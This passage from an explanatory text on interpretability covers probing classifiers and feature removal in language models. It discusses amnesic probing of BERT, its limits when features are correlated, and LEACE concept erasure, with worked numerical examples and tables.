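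In another experiment, the encoders compared strings of letters, and the answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller encoders retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

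These experiments show that a high probe score is not evidence that the task required the feature. The ordinary encoders may still have used tense, since an encoder could use it when it helps and retain it when it doesn't.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly by removing a feature from BERT's hidden states and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They fitted a linear classifier for the feature and projected out its weights. For a single weight vector w, this means

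h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

They then fitted a new classifier to what remained and repeated the process until a classifier's accuracy was at most one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows results for BERT's last layer, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. Without any removal, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%. It was this high because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

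| Feature | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
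| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In the clearest result, a probe could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing them did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting a word that was visible in its input. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends.

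They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a feature's importance for word prediction. This conclusion is less secure, because raw accuracy does not account for how easy each label is to guess. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy in the table but does only 7 points better than always guessing the most common label. If we rank the features by their advantage over that baseline, the rank correlation with the loss of word-prediction accuracy rises from about −0.09 to 0.77. The table therefore does not show that probe scores are useless for predicting importance, though six features are too few to settle the question.

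The number of directions removed is another problem. Removing information about grammatical roles took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing as many random ones lowered accuracy nearly as much. The evidence is much better for parts of speech, where the random control left far more of the accuracy intact.

### Removing one feature can damage another

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the target feature alone would give perfect accuracy. Projecting the probe's weight direction out of the hidden states then damages the correlated feature too. The proof applies to classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

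Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes a person's profession, the sign of the second encodes gender, and the model's output depends only on the first.

| Hidden state | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A gender probe can classify every hidden state correctly with weights of either (0, 1) or (1, 1), but (1, 1) gives a larger margin (1.41 rather than 1), so training the classifier produces those weights. Projecting out this direction makes the first two hidden states identical, so the model's predictions can no longer distinguish their professions. The model's accuracy falls, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been using gender. A second round of removal would leave all four hidden states at (0, 0).

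Removing random directions doesn't control for this damage, since they are unlikely to remove the correlated feature as precisely. Elazar and colleagues partly controlled for it with a second test, in which they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the broad parts of speech and almost fully, to 92.7%, for the detailed ones. For grammatical roles it reached only 73.8%, so in that case the procedure had removed other useful information.

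### Erasing a feature with less damage

*LEACE* (2023) describes a method for removing all linearly accessible information about a category while changing the hidden states as little as possible. The method relies on the fact that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when all categories have the same mean hidden state.

One direction of the proof is short. If all categories have the same mean hidden state, a linear classifier has the same mean prediction for each category, because its mean prediction is its prediction at the mean hidden state. For a convex loss, the average loss within a category is at least the loss at that category's mean prediction. Always guessing the shared mean prediction would therefore do at least as well as the classifier.

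For two categories, let s be the difference between their mean hidden states and h̄ the overall mean. If the covariance matrix Σ_h has an inverse, the LEACE formula simplifies to

h′ = h − s (w·(h − h̄)) / (w·s), with w = Σ_h⁻¹s

Here w points in the same direction as the weights of a least-squares probe. Both methods use a probe to measure how much to remove, but amnesic probing subtracts it along the probe's weights, while LEACE subtracts it along the difference between the means.

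In the example with professions, the least-squares weights also point along (1, 1), but the category means are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so s points along the second coordinate. If the four hidden states are equally common, LEACE turns them into (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). LEACE doesn't change the first coordinate, so the model's output stays the same, and the hidden states no longer contain information about gender.

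LEACE also removes far fewer directions. For k categories, it removes at most k − 1, so it would remove at most 11 for the 12 broad parts of speech, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed 264.

This answers much but not all of Kumar and colleagues' objection. If one gender were more common in one profession, the category means would differ along the first coordinate too, and LEACE would have to change that coordinate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant called SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the task label and still prevents linear prediction of the erased category.

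The guarantee is also narrow. In the exclusive-or example, both categories have the same mean, so LEACE would change nothing, even though a single neuron in the next layer could make the target linearly accessible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that groups with equal means can still differ in ranking. If one group's scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 and the other group's are all 0, both means are 0, but a randomly chosen member of the first group ranks above a member of the second 75% of the time.

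A later layer could also recover an erased feature from the hidden states at other positions. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn. This makes it harder for the model to restore the feature, but each additional erasure could also disturb something else. If the output stays the same after successful erasure, that is good evidence that the model didn't need the linear form of the feature, but a change is harder to interpret if other features correlate with the erased one.

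The table matches each doubt about a high score with the check that addresses it.

| Doubt | Check | Result that supports the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised words | Control task with a random label for each word | The random labels score nearly as well |
| The probe overfitted | Labels shuffled among tokens, scored on the fitting data | The probe fits the shuffled labels |
| The score doesn't depend on training | The same probe on an untrained model | The scores are similar |
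| The probe detected a correlated feature | Conditional probing with that feature as the baseline | Adding the hidden states barely helps |
| The model doesn't use the feature | Erasing or swapping the feature, with random directions as a control | The output changes no more than in the control |
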